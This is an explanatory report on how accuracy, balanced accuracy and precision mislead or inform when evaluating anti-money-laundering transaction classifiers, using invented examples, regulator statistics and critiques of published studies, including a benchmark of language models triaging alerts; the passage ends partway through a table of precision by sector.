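# Evaluation metrics for anti-money-laundering transaction classifiers: accuracy, precision, recall and F1

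## How transaction monitoring produces scores, alerts and labels

Banks use statistical models called classifiers to pick out the few transactions or customers that may involve money laundering. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 measure how well a classifier does this, and all four are calculated from counts of its right and wrong decisions. Those counts depend on what the bank scores, how high a score it treats as suspicious, and whose judgement it accepts as the right answer.

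Money laundering means handling the proceeds of crime in a way that hides where they came from. A drug dealer might pay cash into several accounts in sums too small to attract notice, pass the money through a company and take it back as apparent income. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023), in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, point out that the concept is wider for banks. Under the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international rules, practically any contact with criminal proceeds counts, whatever the customer intended. The recommendations also require banks to know who their customers are and to monitor and report suspicious behaviour. The laws and controls that serve this purpose are called anti-money laundering, or AML.

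### From a payment to a report

Transaction monitoring is a bank's automated review of its customers' transactions for signs of laundering or terrorist financing. In the Netherlands it happens after the payment has gone through, according to the Dutch Banking Association's August 2026 white paper, *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*. Traditional monitoring uses fixed rules, such as flagging every cash deposit above €10,000, while a machine-learning model weighs many features of a customer's behaviour together. Whatever a rule or model flags becomes an alert, and an analyst checks whether the behaviour has a plausible explanation. If the analyst cannot reasonably exclude laundering or terrorist financing, the bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the national financial intelligence unit, which analyses such reports and passes the serious ones to law enforcement.

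*Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) describes how DNB, Norway's largest bank, identifies and reports suspicious transactions. A set of rules raises alerts. Staff give each alert a simplified manual check and drop those that look legitimate. They group the rest into cases, each built around one main suspect, so one case may include several alerts about the same person. Experienced investigators then review the cases and decide which to report.

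The researchers tested their model on data from the second half of 2016, which included 2,557 transactions that had raised an alert. Staff had dropped 2,186 of these before the case stage. The other 371 went into cases, and 147 of them ended in a report. The researchers had kept only one alerted transaction per case, so these numbers are not DNB's raw volumes. About 94% of the alerts led to no report, which is not unusual. Jensen and Iosifidis cite a false alarm rate of over 98% for rule-based systems.

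A classifier can raise alerts itself by scoring every transaction or customer in its scope. It can also work as a triage model, which scores only the alerts that rules have already raised, and closes or ranks them. In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021) built a triage model on about half a million alerted transfers from one bank. They report that it removes 80% of the false positives and keeps over 90% of the true positives.

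That 90% is a share of what the rules had caught. A launderer who triggered no rule is absent from the data, so no triage model can find them. The share of suspicious cases also differs a great deal between the two designs. Just under 3% of the alerted accounts in this dataset were suspicious, which is low but far higher than the share among all of a bank's accounts. A triage model and an alert-generating model can therefore get the same score on a metric even though they have done quite different things.

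### Scoring transactions or scoring customers

Jensen and Iosifidis note that a bank may raise alarms on a transaction, an account or a client. A client can hold several accounts, each with many transactions. The argument for monitoring accounts or clients is that it is often impossible to tell from a single payment whether it is laundering. Jullum and colleagues argue for working at the transaction level. In Norway, a customer whom the bank has reported gets no warning and can carry on as before, so the bank may report the same person several times and clear them in between. Labelling each transaction avoids the contradictions that would then arise in a label on the customer.

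The same model output can produce different numbers of hits and misses depending on whether they are counted by transaction or by customer. For example, a customer might have ten transactions, two of them suspicious, and the model might flag one of those two. Counting by transaction gives one hit and one miss, while counting by customer gives one hit and no misses.

Researchers sometimes have labels for one unit, such as transfers, but need them for another, such as accounts. In the study by Eddin and colleagues, the bank had labelled transfers by whether they were part of a SAR, but the researchers wanted to score accounts day by day. They marked an account as suspicious on any day when it took part in a suspicious transfer. If both accounts in the transfer are in the data, both are marked, so the account of a fraud victim who paid a launderer would count as suspicious too.

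An experiment on Bitcoin data shows how much the choice of level can change investigators' work. In *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?*, Malik (2026) trained one model on transactions and another on addresses, converted the transaction scores into address scores, and compared the top 1% of addresses from each. Over ten test periods, the two lists had a mean Jaccard overlap (shared entries divided by all entries on either list) of 0.374, which is about the overlap between two equally long lists that share a little over half their entries. In one comparison, the list built from transaction scores held 30.2 known illicit addresses per 100 reviews and the address model's list held 4.3, although the address model also had all the transaction features. The gap was not stable, and in two periods the address-level list was more than 91% illicit. The sizes of these effects may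 not carry over to banks, because a Bitcoin address is not a bank customer and one person can control many addresses. But at a bank too, the choice of level can change which people investigators review, even with the same data and review budget.

### Scores, thresholds and the confusion matrix

A score is a number that the model assigns to each case, and a case is whatever the bank chooses to score. In the notation of Jensen and Iosifidis, a good system estimates F(x) = P(y = 1 | x), the probability that a case with features x ought to be reported. The label y is 1 for a positive case, which counts as suspicious under the chosen definition, and 0 for a negative case. The bank picks a threshold ε, and cases with F(x) ≥ ε become alerts while the rest pass without review. Prevalence, the share of all scored cases that are positive, depends on the data and the label, so moving the threshold doesn't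 change it.

At any one threshold, each case falls into one of four cells. The table of these cells is the confusion matrix.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **Negative** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

A false negative is a missed case and a false positive is a false alert. Changing the threshold changes the confusion matrix even if the model stays the same, so precision and recall figures mean little without the threshold used.

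From here on, this report uses one invented example. A classifier scores 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are positive, so prevalence is 0.1%. A transaction is positive if a full and competent investigation would lead the bank to report it. The bank considers a low threshold (setting A) and a high one (setting B).

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting A** (low threshold) | 800 | 7,200 | 200 | 991,800 | 8,000 |
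| **Setting B** (high threshold) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 998,500 | 1,000 |

Moving from A to B means 7,000 fewer alerts for the analysts, of which 6,700 were false and 300 were real. Whether that is an improvement depends on the bank's priorities, and each of the common metrics has an assumption about those priorities built in, usually unstated.

The example gives exact counts of false negatives and true negatives. No bank has these, because nobody reviews most of the transactions below the threshold. Analysts examine every alert, but the counts of true and false positives still depend on the accuracy of the labels.

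### What a positive label can mean

The Dutch Banking Association lists three labels that banks use: whether staff escalated the matter internally, whether the bank filed a SAR, and whether it ended its relationship with the customer. Researchers can add two from outside the bank: whether the police used the report and whether the case led to a conviction. The association writes in its white paper that "There is no gold standard for labels in TM [transaction monitoring]" and that, among its three labels, one from a later stage of escalation is not necessarily more accurate or more useful. The association represents the banks that build these models, which may bias its view, but figures from public authorities support the same conclusion.

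A SAR records that a bank could not rule out laundering, which is a low bar and leaves much to the reviewer's judgement. Some reports do not require even that much suspicion. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026), from the Dutch financial intelligence unit, counts over 3 million incoming reports of unusual transactions from all sectors. Of these, 60% were based on a fixed criterion, such as a credit card payment above €15,000, that obliges the institution to report even if it suspects nothing. A researcher who used "reported" as the label without removing such reports would mostly be training a model to recognise large payments.

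Reporting habits also affect the labels. Suppose a criminal defrauds a victim through 100 payments of €1,000. The rules allow a Dutch bank to report either a single combined transaction of €100,000 or all 100 payments. If banks used their own reports as labels, the same behaviour would produce one positive at a bank that combined the payments and 100 at a bank that reported them separately.

Dismissing a customer is a more drastic step than filing a report, but a label based on dismissal partly reflects the bank's appetite for risk. Dutch banks each make this decision according to their own appetite, so a cautious bank and a tolerant one would label the same customer differently. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of MROS, the Swiss financial intelligence unit, records 7,770 notices that an institution had ended a relationship after filing a SAR. Only 7.6% of them related to cases that the unit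 forwarded to prosecutors that year, partly because the law lets an institution end the relationship if the unit has not announced within 40 working days that it is passing the information on. Even so, dismissal was a poor indicator that the authorities had taken a case seriously.

Use by the authorities sounds like an independent check. It also depends on what they already know and how many people they have. The Dutch unit declared 92,043 transactions suspicious in 2025 and shared them with investigative and security services. More than half, 47,047, came from matching its database against people whom investigators already suspected. A careful launderer unknown to the police had less chance of earning this label than a clumsy one with an open file. The total was 22.3% lower than in 2024, and FIU-the Netherlands attributes part of the fall in its own case files to the departure of experienced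 investigators, a cause that has nothing to do with how suspicious the transactions were. (The 92,043 are not a subset of the year's 3 million reports, so dividing one by the other gives no success rate.)

A few decisions to send cases to prosecutors can change the labels of thousands of reports. In Switzerland, MROS received 21,087 SARs in 2025 and by the end of the year had used 4,414 of them, or 21%, in cases it sent to prosecutors. Four very large cases accounted for 3,500 of these, and without them the share would be about 4%. The 2025 cases also used 1,907 SARs from 2024, all of which a researcher who fixed the labels at the end of 2024 would have marked as negative.

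Conviction is the strictest label and the hardest to obtain. German prosecutors sent their country's financial intelligence unit 41,743 notices of outcomes in 2025, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary of the unit's report. About 96% concerned proceedings that prosecutors had discontinued. Another 1,669 concerned judgments, penalty orders, court decisions or indictments, so the number of convictions must be smaller than that. The unit argues that a discontinued case does not make the original report useless, because investigators regularly use the unit's intelligence on the underlying crime, such as fraud, when no laundering charge follows. The outcome is often unknown. At the end of 2025 the Swiss unit knew the status of proceedings in only half of the cases it had forwarded between 2020 and 2023, and Jensen and Iosifidis note that banks generally receive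 little feedback on their reports.

Jullum and colleagues train their model to predict whether a transaction is reported, because a Norwegian bank's legal task is to decide whether a transaction is suspicious, and what a court later makes of it is in principle not the bank's concern. This argument is sound for a tool meant to support that decision, but it limits what the results can show. A model that predicted SARs perfectly would reproduce the bank's reporting decisions, including the bad ones, and its score would give no evidence on whether those decisions help to catch anyone.

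### One model, several confusion matrices

Two studies of the bank DNB, covering nearly the same years, define positive transactions differently. Jullum and colleagues count a transaction as positive if the bank reported it. *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering* counts every transaction that the compliance team thoroughly investigated, whether or not the bank reported it.

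The test set of Jullum and colleagues had 4,967 transactions after the researchers added 2,410 ordinary ones that had raised no alert. Under the first definition, 147 of these are positives, a prevalence of 3.0%. Under the second, the 224 transactions that investigators examined and did not report are also positives, which brings the total to 371 and the prevalence to 7.5%. If a model flagged all 224, they would be false positives under the first definition and true positives under the second.

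In the study with the wider label, most of the investigated cases had gone to the authorities, compared with only 40% in Jullum and colleagues' test set. The thinning of the data may explain the difference. The two labels might therefore overlap more in one sample than in another, even at the same bank.

A smaller invented example shows all four cells changing. A model scores 1,000 transactions and raises 50 alerts. Staff open a case on 20 of the alerts, and on 5 other transactions that they learned about in another way. (This happens often. In Switzerland, 29.2% of SARs cite third-party information as a ground for suspicion, and 28.1% cite transaction monitoring.) The bank reports 10 of the 25 transactions, ends its relationship with the customers behind 4, and later learns that the police used 2.

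| What counts as positive | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff opened a case | 20 | 30 | 5 | 945 |
| Bank filed a SAR | 9 | 41 | 1 | 949 |
| Bank dismissed the customer | 3 | 47 | 1 | 949 |
| Police used the report | 1 | 49 | 1 | 949 |

Every row uses the same model, threshold and 50 alerts. The model flags 80% of the positives under the first label, 90% under the second, 75% under the third and 50% under the last, while false alerts rise from 30 to 49. The last two rows have so few positives that one case more or less would change the percentage flagged substantially, which is a common problem with strict labels.

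The choice of label can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a second model also raises 50 alerts, and catches 22 of the 25 cases but only 7 of the 10 transactions that the bank reported. It scores higher than the first model in the first row and lower in the second. Published results that use different labels therefore cannot be ranked against each other, even if the metrics look similar.

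### Wrong labels on cases that someone reviewed

Once a bank has settled on a label, its staff can still apply it wrongly. *AMLgentex* (2025), which presents a simulator for laundering research, notes that investigators who see a constant stream of false alerts may flag a transaction purely out of caution, which creates a false positive label. They may also close a case that was real. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a study of money mules (people who pass criminal money through their accounts) at one institution, took its labels from police filings and analysts' confirmations. It notes that filings can arrive late and that analysts can disagree about borderline cases.

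The damage from such errors depends on the threshold. Suppose analysts review every alert and misjudge one in ten of both the true and the false positives. In setting B of the running example, they dismiss 50 of the 500 true positives and report 50 of the 500 false positives. The bank's records still show 500 reported alerts and 500 dismissed ones, so the 100 wrong labels don't change the totals.

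In setting A, the same analysts dismiss 80 of the 800 true positives and report 720 of the 7,200 false ones, so the records show 1,440 true positives instead of 800. Because false alerts greatly outnumber real cases at the low threshold, the same 10% error rate produces far more needless reports than missed ones and nearly doubles the apparent precision. The equal error rates are assumed to simplify the arithmetic. Real rates could differ between the two kinds of error, particularly where a missed report carries more risk for the bank than a needless one.

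Banks can check for this by having experienced analysts re-examine a sample of reviewed alerts, as the Dutch Banking Association recommends. This is better at catching carelessness than habits that the whole department shares.

A model can also learn habits that investigators share. Jullum and colleagues gave their model, as one input, the proportion of a party's earlier transactions that had led to an alert, a case or a report. That is sensible, since past suspicion probably predicts future suspicion. But the investigators who produced the labels also looked at background information about the parties. If they relied on a customer's record when deciding whether to report, the model's predictions are scored as correct when they match those decisions, whether or not the investigators' reasoning was right.

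### Synthetic data

Researchers can avoid unreliable labels by simulating transactions. A simulator creates accounts and payments, including some laundering schemes, and records which payments belong to a scheme. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023) argues for this approach because real labels usually miss many instances of laundering, and a single bank sees only its own side of a scheme that runs through several banks. Every label in simulated data is conclusive, so researchers can fill in all four cells of the confusion matrix and compare models exactly.

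Labels in simulated data are exact, but they cover only the laundering schemes that the programmers wrote. A positive is a payment in one of those schemes, and a negative is any other payment, so a high score shows only that a model can find the schemes its testers thought of. *TransXion* (2026), which proposes a better simulator, argues that many earlier benchmarks plant patterns that follow templates, and that a model that learns predictable templates can look more robust than it is. The number of false positives is also artificial, because it depends on how strangely the simulated innocent customers behave, and real customers do many unusual things for lawful reasons.

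*A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* (Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2023) describes SynthAML, a dataset modelled on real records from the Danish bank Spar Nord. It holds 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions, and the paper's experiments indicate that performance on it can carry over to real data. Because the dataset is built around alerts, it is better suited to testing triage models than models meant to search all of a bank's transactions. It is also based on a single bank, whose customers and alerts may not resemble those of other banks.

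*AMLgentex* lets researchers deliberately corrupt the labels in simulated data by hiding some, flipping others, or randomly flagging accounts connected to a known launderer. Because they also have the true labels, researchers can train a model on the corrupted labels, score it against both sets, and measure how much the errors distort each metric. Real bank data can't be used this way because it has only one set of labels.

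## Accuracy and the problem of rare positives

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, counting both the positives it flags and the negatives it leaves alone:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

In the running example, setting A classifies 992,600 of the 1,000,000 transactions correctly, an accuracy of 99.26%. Setting B classifies 999,000 correctly, or 99.90%. A bank that flagged nothing would also have an accuracy of 99.90%, because it would be right on all 999,000 negatives and wrong on all 1,000 positives. Setting B also makes 1,000 errors, made up of 500 misses and 500 false alerts.

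Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer B to no monitoring. It also ranks A last, although A catches 800 of the 1,000 positives and B catches only 500.

### Why the negatives decide the result

Specificity is the share of negatives that the classifier leaves alone, TN / (TN + FP), which is one minus the false-positive rate. Hu and Dong (2014), in *A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems*, write accuracy as a weighted average of recall and specificity:

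accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

For setting A this gives 0.001 × 80% + 0.999 × 99.28%, or 0.08% + 99.18%. For setting B it gives 0.05% + 99.85%. With a prevalence of 0.1%, even perfect recall would contribute only 0.1 percentage points to accuracy. Moving from B to A adds 0.03 points through higher recall but subtracts 0.67 points through lower specificity, so accuracy falls by 0.64 points.

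Missing labels make flagging nothing look even better. Suppose a bank counts every unreviewed transaction as negative. B's 500 misses are then recorded as true negatives, and its recorded accuracy rises to 99.95%. A system that flagged nothing would have no recorded positives and would score 100%.

Some recent AML research avoids accuracy for this reason. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), where 0.10% of transactions are illicit, calls accuracy uninformative and omits it. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), with about the same prevalence, uses measures closer to investigators' concerns, such as the number of alerts per 10,000 transactions. *BlazingAML* (2026), which presents a fast method for finding laundering patterns in payment networks, warns that a model can reach deceptively high accuracy by predicting "non-laundering" every time.

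### The value judgement inside accuracy

One miss lowers accuracy by exactly as much as one false alert. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows this by comparing accuracy with expected cost. To calculate expected cost, an evaluator assigns a weight to each kind of error, adds up the weights of all the errors made and divides by the number of cases. If both weights are 1, the result is the error rate, which is one minus accuracy. Anyone who chooses a model by its accuracy is therefore treating misses and false alerts as equally serious, whether or not they mean to.

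Setting A catches 300 more cases than B but raises 6,700 more false alerts, about 22 for each extra case. At a cost ratio of 1, the additional false alerts outweigh the extra cases, so accuracy favours B.

By the same reasoning, a classifier beats the flag-nothing baseline on accuracy only if more than half of its alerts are real, because each true positive removes one error and each false positive adds one. Many monitoring systems fall far short of that. About 94% of the alerts in the DNB test data led to no report, so turning the bank's rules off would have raised accuracy. The system in the money-mule study, *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, is an exception. The share of its alerts that proved genuine rose from 61% to over 89% during a one-month deployment.

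Ferrer recommends dividing a system's expected cost by the lowest expected cost achievable by giving every case the same answer. A value above 1 means that the system is worse than this constant answer. If missed cases and false alerts are weighted equally, B scores 1.0 and A scores 7.4, because A makes 7,400 errors and flagging nothing makes 1,000. Few banks or supervisors would accept equal weighting if asked openly, but if a missed case really were no worse than a false alert, a bank should not run setting A.

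### Balanced accuracy

The usual fix is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which gives positives and negatives equal weight however many there are of each. Setting A scores 89.6% and setting B scores 75.0%. Flagging no transactions scores 50%, as does flagging all of them.

This order looks much more sensible. Hu and Dong call a metric "proper" for data with a rare class if an error on the rare class lowers the score more than an error on the common one. Balanced accuracy is proper by this definition, unlike ordinary accuracy. But a bank also needs to know how much more the rare-class error lowers the score, which the definition doesn't specify.

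In the running example, one miss lowers balanced accuracy by 1/2,000, because there are 1,000 positives and recall makes up half the score. One false alert lowers it by 1/1,998,000, because there are 999,000 negatives. One miss therefore lowers balanced accuracy as much as 999 false alerts. In general, the number of false alerts equivalent to one miss is the ratio of negatives to positives.

A third, much lower threshold might catch 900 of the positives and raise 90,000 false alerts. Its balanced accuracy would be 90.5%, higher than setting A's, but the bank would have to review 90,900 alerts instead of 8,000, with 828 more false alerts for each of the 100 extra cases. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* assumes that an alert takes an analyst an hour. At that rate, a lower threshold could add up to 999 hours of review, or about 25 working weeks, for each extra suspicious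 transaction and still raise balanced accuracy. A bank might accept that much work for some crimes, but only by coincidence would the right limit equal the ratio of negatives to positives in its data.

The number of false alerts that balanced accuracy equates with one miss also changes with the data or the label, even if the bank's priorities stay the same. In the DNB test set, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as about 33 false alerts if only reported transactions count as positive, and as much as about 12 if all investigated ones do.

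*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, lists independence from prevalence as an advantage of balanced accuracy. A model with the same recall and specificity on two datasets does get the same score on both, which makes the results easier to compare, but the weight the score implicitly gives a missed positive relative to a false alarm changes with prevalence. The guide's alternative is expected cost, which lets the evaluator enter the prevalence expected in use. It also notes the objection that knowing this prevalence in advance is a strong assumption for a new application. That objection is especially relevant in AML, where most positives may never be discovered.

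*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical classifiers, treats the weight given to each type of error and the class mix as two separate choices. Balanced accuracy changes the class mix, and the error weights follow from that change. Evaluators who know how much a missed positive matters to them can set the weights directly.

Weighting by class size is easier to defend in training, where it stops a model from ignoring the rare class. In *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026), one model is trained with each laundering case weighted by the ratio of negatives to positives, the same ratio balanced accuracy uses to weight a missed laundering case against a false alarm. The researchers then choose the threshold separately, on validation data, so the training weight does not determine how many alerts the model raises.

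### A study in which the best accuracy went to models that found nothing

In *Detection of Money Laundering Activities using Supervised Learning Techniques*, Yap and Mohd Salleh (2026) publish full confusion matrices for three models, so readers can check every figure. They used simulated transactions from IBM. Their file had 1,048,575 rows, exactly as many as fit below a header in an Excel sheet, so it was probably a truncated copy of a larger dataset. After they removed outliers, 710,835 transactions remained, of which 548 (0.077%) were laundering. The abstract gives 0.00077%, which is a hundred times too low. The test set held 142,167 transactions, 116 of them positive.

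| Model | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3 | 90 | 113 | 141,961 | 99.86% | 51.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 0 | 0 | 116 | 142,051 | 99.92% | 50.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0 | 1 | 116 | 142,050 | 99.92% | 50.0% |

Naive Bayes is equivalent to a baseline that flags nothing. The nearest-neighbour model is slightly less accurate because its only alert was false. The random forest has the lowest accuracy of the three models, but it is the only one that detected any laundering.

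Yap and Mohd Salleh also used accuracy to tune their nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a transaction by a vote among the most similar past transactions. They set the number of neighbours to eight because that gave the highest average accuracy in cross-validation, 0.999229. To six decimal places, this equals the share of negatives in their cleaned dataset, so a model that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate.

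The researchers recognise that the high accuracy of the last two models is misleading. Yet they call the random forest's 99.86% "reasonable" because its confusion matrix contains no zeros, and in their conclusion they count it against the model that it did not have the highest accuracy. They also describe its macro-average recall of 0.5126 as moderate, though "barely above the baseline" would be a fairer description. For two classes, macro-average recall is the same as balanced accuracy, and a model that flags nothing scores 0.5. The forest caught 3 of 116 cases.

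### How rebalanced test data makes accuracy look meaningful

A researcher can make a classifier compare better with the flag-nothing baseline by raising the share of positives in the test set. This can be done by discarding most of the negatives or by oversampling, which adds copies of the positives or artificial cases that resemble them. The table shows how accuracy in the running example changes with the share of positives if recall and specificity stay the same.

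| Share of positives in the test set | Flag nothing | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the real share) | 99.90% | 99.26% | 99.90% |
| One third | 66.7% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| One half | 50.0% | 89.6% | 75.0% |

In the lower rows, accuracy varies more widely and both settings clearly beat flagging nothing, even though neither setting has improved. When half the test set is positive, accuracy equals balanced accuracy and has the same hidden drawback, because each negative left in the sample stands for 999 in the bank's data. The ranking of A and B flips when positives make up about 2.2% of the test set, so a researcher's choice of how many negatives to keep may also determine which setting scores higher.

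*DPxFin* (Kanagavelu, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on data of this kind. The paper studies federated learning, in which several banks train a shared model without pooling their records. To protect customers' privacy, each bank adds random noise to what it sends, and the paper proposes a way to adjust the amount. The source data is again IBM's simulation, with about 5,000 laundering transactions among 5 million.

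The researchers enlarged the laundering class with SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between similar real ones. This brought the dataset to over 7.5 million records, 20% of which they then set aside for testing. If the added records were all positives, about a third of the test set was positive, compared with 0.1% of the source data, and a model that flagged nothing would have been about 67% accurate. The reported accuracies are 92–94% without privacy noise and 87–91% with it.

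These models clearly learned something, but the figures are a poor guide to how they would perform on the original data. If the best model's 94% accuracy held equally for positives and negatives, it would raise about 300,000 false alerts on the 5 million original transactions. Its accuracy would still be 94%, well below the 99.9% for flagging nothing. Rebalancing also inflates precision, because it leaves far fewer negatives per positive that could trigger false alerts.

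A second problem is that the oversampling came before the split, so nearly all the positives in the test set are artificial, and many are blends of cases in the training set. These are easier to detect than laundering that was not in the training data.

The paper also reports recall, which might seem to fill the gap. In all 18 results, however, recall equals accuracy to two decimal places. The likely explanation is that the researchers averaged recall over both classes in proportion to their size, and by the formula at the start of this section that average is accuracy. (Micro-averaged F1 is accuracy under another name too.)

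The main comparison in *DPxFin*, between its own noise scheme and a fixed amount of noise, is less affected because both methods were tested on the same data. The claim to beat an earlier federated model "by a substantial margin" is weaker. That model's best accuracy was 85.71%, but comparing accuracy across studies means little unless their test sets had the same share of positives. Yap and Mohd Salleh used data from the same simulator, and two of their models had higher accuracy than any reported in *DPxFin* without detecting any laundering transactions.

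### A benchmark of alert investigations

Accuracy needs a baseline even when positives are not extremely rare. In December 2026 Bretton AI released L1 AML Bench, which tests how well 14 large language models investigate alerts. In each of 79 cases, the model must decide whether to escalate the alert or close it. Randall (2026) reports in *Can AI spot AML red flags?* that the models matched human analysts' decisions 65% of the time, and that eight of the 14 missed necessary escalations more often than they wrongly flagged harmless activity.

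Whether 65% is good depends on how many of the 79 cases needed escalation, which Randall's article does not report. A system that closed every alert would match the analysts on all the harmless cases, while one that escalated every alert would match them on the rest. Both systems would score below 65% only if between 28 and 51 of the cases needed escalation. Otherwise, one of them would score higher than the average model without using any information from the case files.

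Real alert queues can fall well outside it. Closing every alert in the DNB test data would have matched the bank's reporting decisions for 94% of alerts. In the money-mule deployment, escalating every alert would have been right for about 89% of them.

The finding about missed escalations is inconclusive because "more often" could refer to numbers or to rates. Suppose 20 of the 79 cases needed escalation, and a model missed 10 of them and wrongly escalated 18 of the other 59. It would have fewer misses than false escalations, but its miss rate would be 50% and its false-escalation rate 31%. It would match the analysts in 51 cases, or 65%, while closing every case would match them in 75%.

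The benchmark's headline result is harder to match by giving the same answer every time, because to pass a case, a model must make the right decision and also write an accurate, defensible record of it. Only 28% of attempts did both. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43%, and Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 40%, a difference of about two cases. The 43% includes harmless alerts that the model correctly closed and excludes suspicious ones that it correctly escalated but documented badly, so Randall's conclusion that AI at best "catches less than half" misreads the figure as the share of suspicious cases caught.

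Bretton AI has a commercial interest in the outcome, as Randall points out. Its product page, *AI agents for financial crime compliance*, offers agents that investigate alerts and draft reports, and poor results for general-purpose models could help the company sell a specialised product. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a good reason to publish the number of escalations and how often two analysts agree on the same case.

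### When accuracy is acceptable

Ferrer accepts that the error rate may be an appropriate metric when all errors are equally serious. Some tasks around transaction monitoring come close to this. For example, a bank might use a classifier to send each alert to one of two specialist teams. If a misrouted alert causes the same short delay in either direction, accuracy measures what the bank cares about, even if one team receives far more alerts than the other.

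The test set should have the same class mix as the cases the classifier will meet in use, and the report should give the model's accuracy alongside the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. If 90% of alerts belong with one team, a model that routes alerts with 92% accuracy makes only a fifth fewer errors than sending every alert to that team. A bank should not use accuracy to choose a model or threshold for deciding which transactions to investigate, because a miss and a false alert have very different consequences.

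## Precision, the share of alerts worth investigating

Precision is the share of a bank's alerts that are positive:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

In the running example, setting A raises 8,000 alerts, 800 of them positive, for a precision of 10%. Setting B raises 1,000 alerts, 500 of them positive, for a precision of 50%. The bank's analysts therefore review an average of ten alerts to find one real case at setting A, and two at setting B.

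True negatives don't appear in the formula, so a classifier can't get a high precision just by leaving innocent transactions unflagged. The baseline is also lower than for accuracy, because flagging transactions at random would give a precision equal to the prevalence, 0.1%. A's precision is 100 times that. Precision is undefined for a system that flags nothing, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

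Precision is an average over all alerts, so it can be much higher than the precision of the alerts added by lowering the threshold. Every transaction above the high threshold is also above the low one, so A's alerts include all of B's. The 7,000 alerts that A adds contain 300 real cases, a precision of 4.3%. A bank deciding whether to move from B to A should look at that figure, because A's overall precision of 10% includes cases that B already catches.

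### Two quantities called the false-positive rate

The share of alerts that are false is one minus precision. For setting A, 7,200 of the 8,000 alerts are false, or 90%. The false-positive rate instead divides false alerts by all negatives, FP / (FP + TN). For setting A, that is 7,200 of 999,000 negatives, or 0.72%.

Writers on AML often say "false-positive rate" when they mean the share of alerts that are false. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs, reports that most monitoring systems have "high false-positive rates (approximately 90%-95% on average)". Taken literally, this would mean that banks flag at least nine in ten innocent transactions. In the running example, a false-positive rate of 95% would produce 949,050 false alerts. Even if the system also caught all 1,000 positives, its precision would be about 0.105%, barely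 better than picking transactions at random. The 90–95% must be the share of alerts that are false, so precision is 5–10%.

The abstract of Oztas's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Transaction Monitoring Controls to Detect Money Laundering Using Machine Learning*, uses "false-positive rate" in two senses. It first gives rule-based systems a rate above 95%, which must be the share of alerts that are false. It then says a new model cuts the false-positive rate by 17% at a true-positive rate of 98%, using the standard meaning, the share of legitimate transactions that are flagged. If recall stays the same, a 17% cut in the standard rate lowers the share of false alerts only from 95% to 94%, not to the roughly 79% a reader might infer by treating the two rates as the same quantity.

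### The evidence for the 95% figure

The common claim that about 95% of alerts are false usually rests on weak sources. Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's blog, attributes "90 to 95 percent" to a report by the consultancy PwC. Oztas interviewed eight specialists, one of whom said "I think" before putting the industry standard at about 90 to 95%. A paper hosted by Swift, the interbank messaging network, puts false alerts at roughly 70–95% and the share of alerts that lead to a report at 2–10%, but warns that performance data are difficult to collate. If every unreported alert were false, 90–98% of alerts would be false, so the paper probably doesn't count as false some alerts that analysts took seriously but did not report.

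The best available count comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, by the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking trade group. The 19 large and midsize banks that supplied figures reviewed approximately 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about 4 SARs for every 100 alerts.

The division is rough because the two totals don't cover quite the same things. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice from the US financial intelligence unit, notes that the alerts concerned only money laundering, while the SARs also covered fraud. That makes 4% too high. The notice also says that a bank may report several cases in one SAR, and that one case may come from several alerts. Both make 4% too low as a share of alerts that contributed to a report. The published totals don't show which effect is larger.

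The same survey shows that precision depends heavily on what counts as a positive. FinCEN treats an alert as a false positive if the bank never turns it into a case, and cites the survey's finding that banks filed SARs on 42% of cases. If 4% of alerts led to a SAR, then about 9.5% became cases, so roughly 90% of alerts were false positives by FinCEN's definition. Banks that kept records reported that a median of 4% of their SARs led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, or about one alert in 600, although investigators can also search the reports in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

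An individual bank's precision can be far from the average. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine SARs. Its precision was 0.13% if SARs count as true positives and 0.9% if investigations do.

The type of business also affects precision. The consultancy EY (2018) surveyed a small number of institutions, mostly about their European operations. It separated alerts that led to a SAR from those that were worth investigating but went no further.

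| Sector | Precision if only SARs count | Precision if all alerts worth investigating count |
|---|---|---|
| Retail banking | 14% | 23% |
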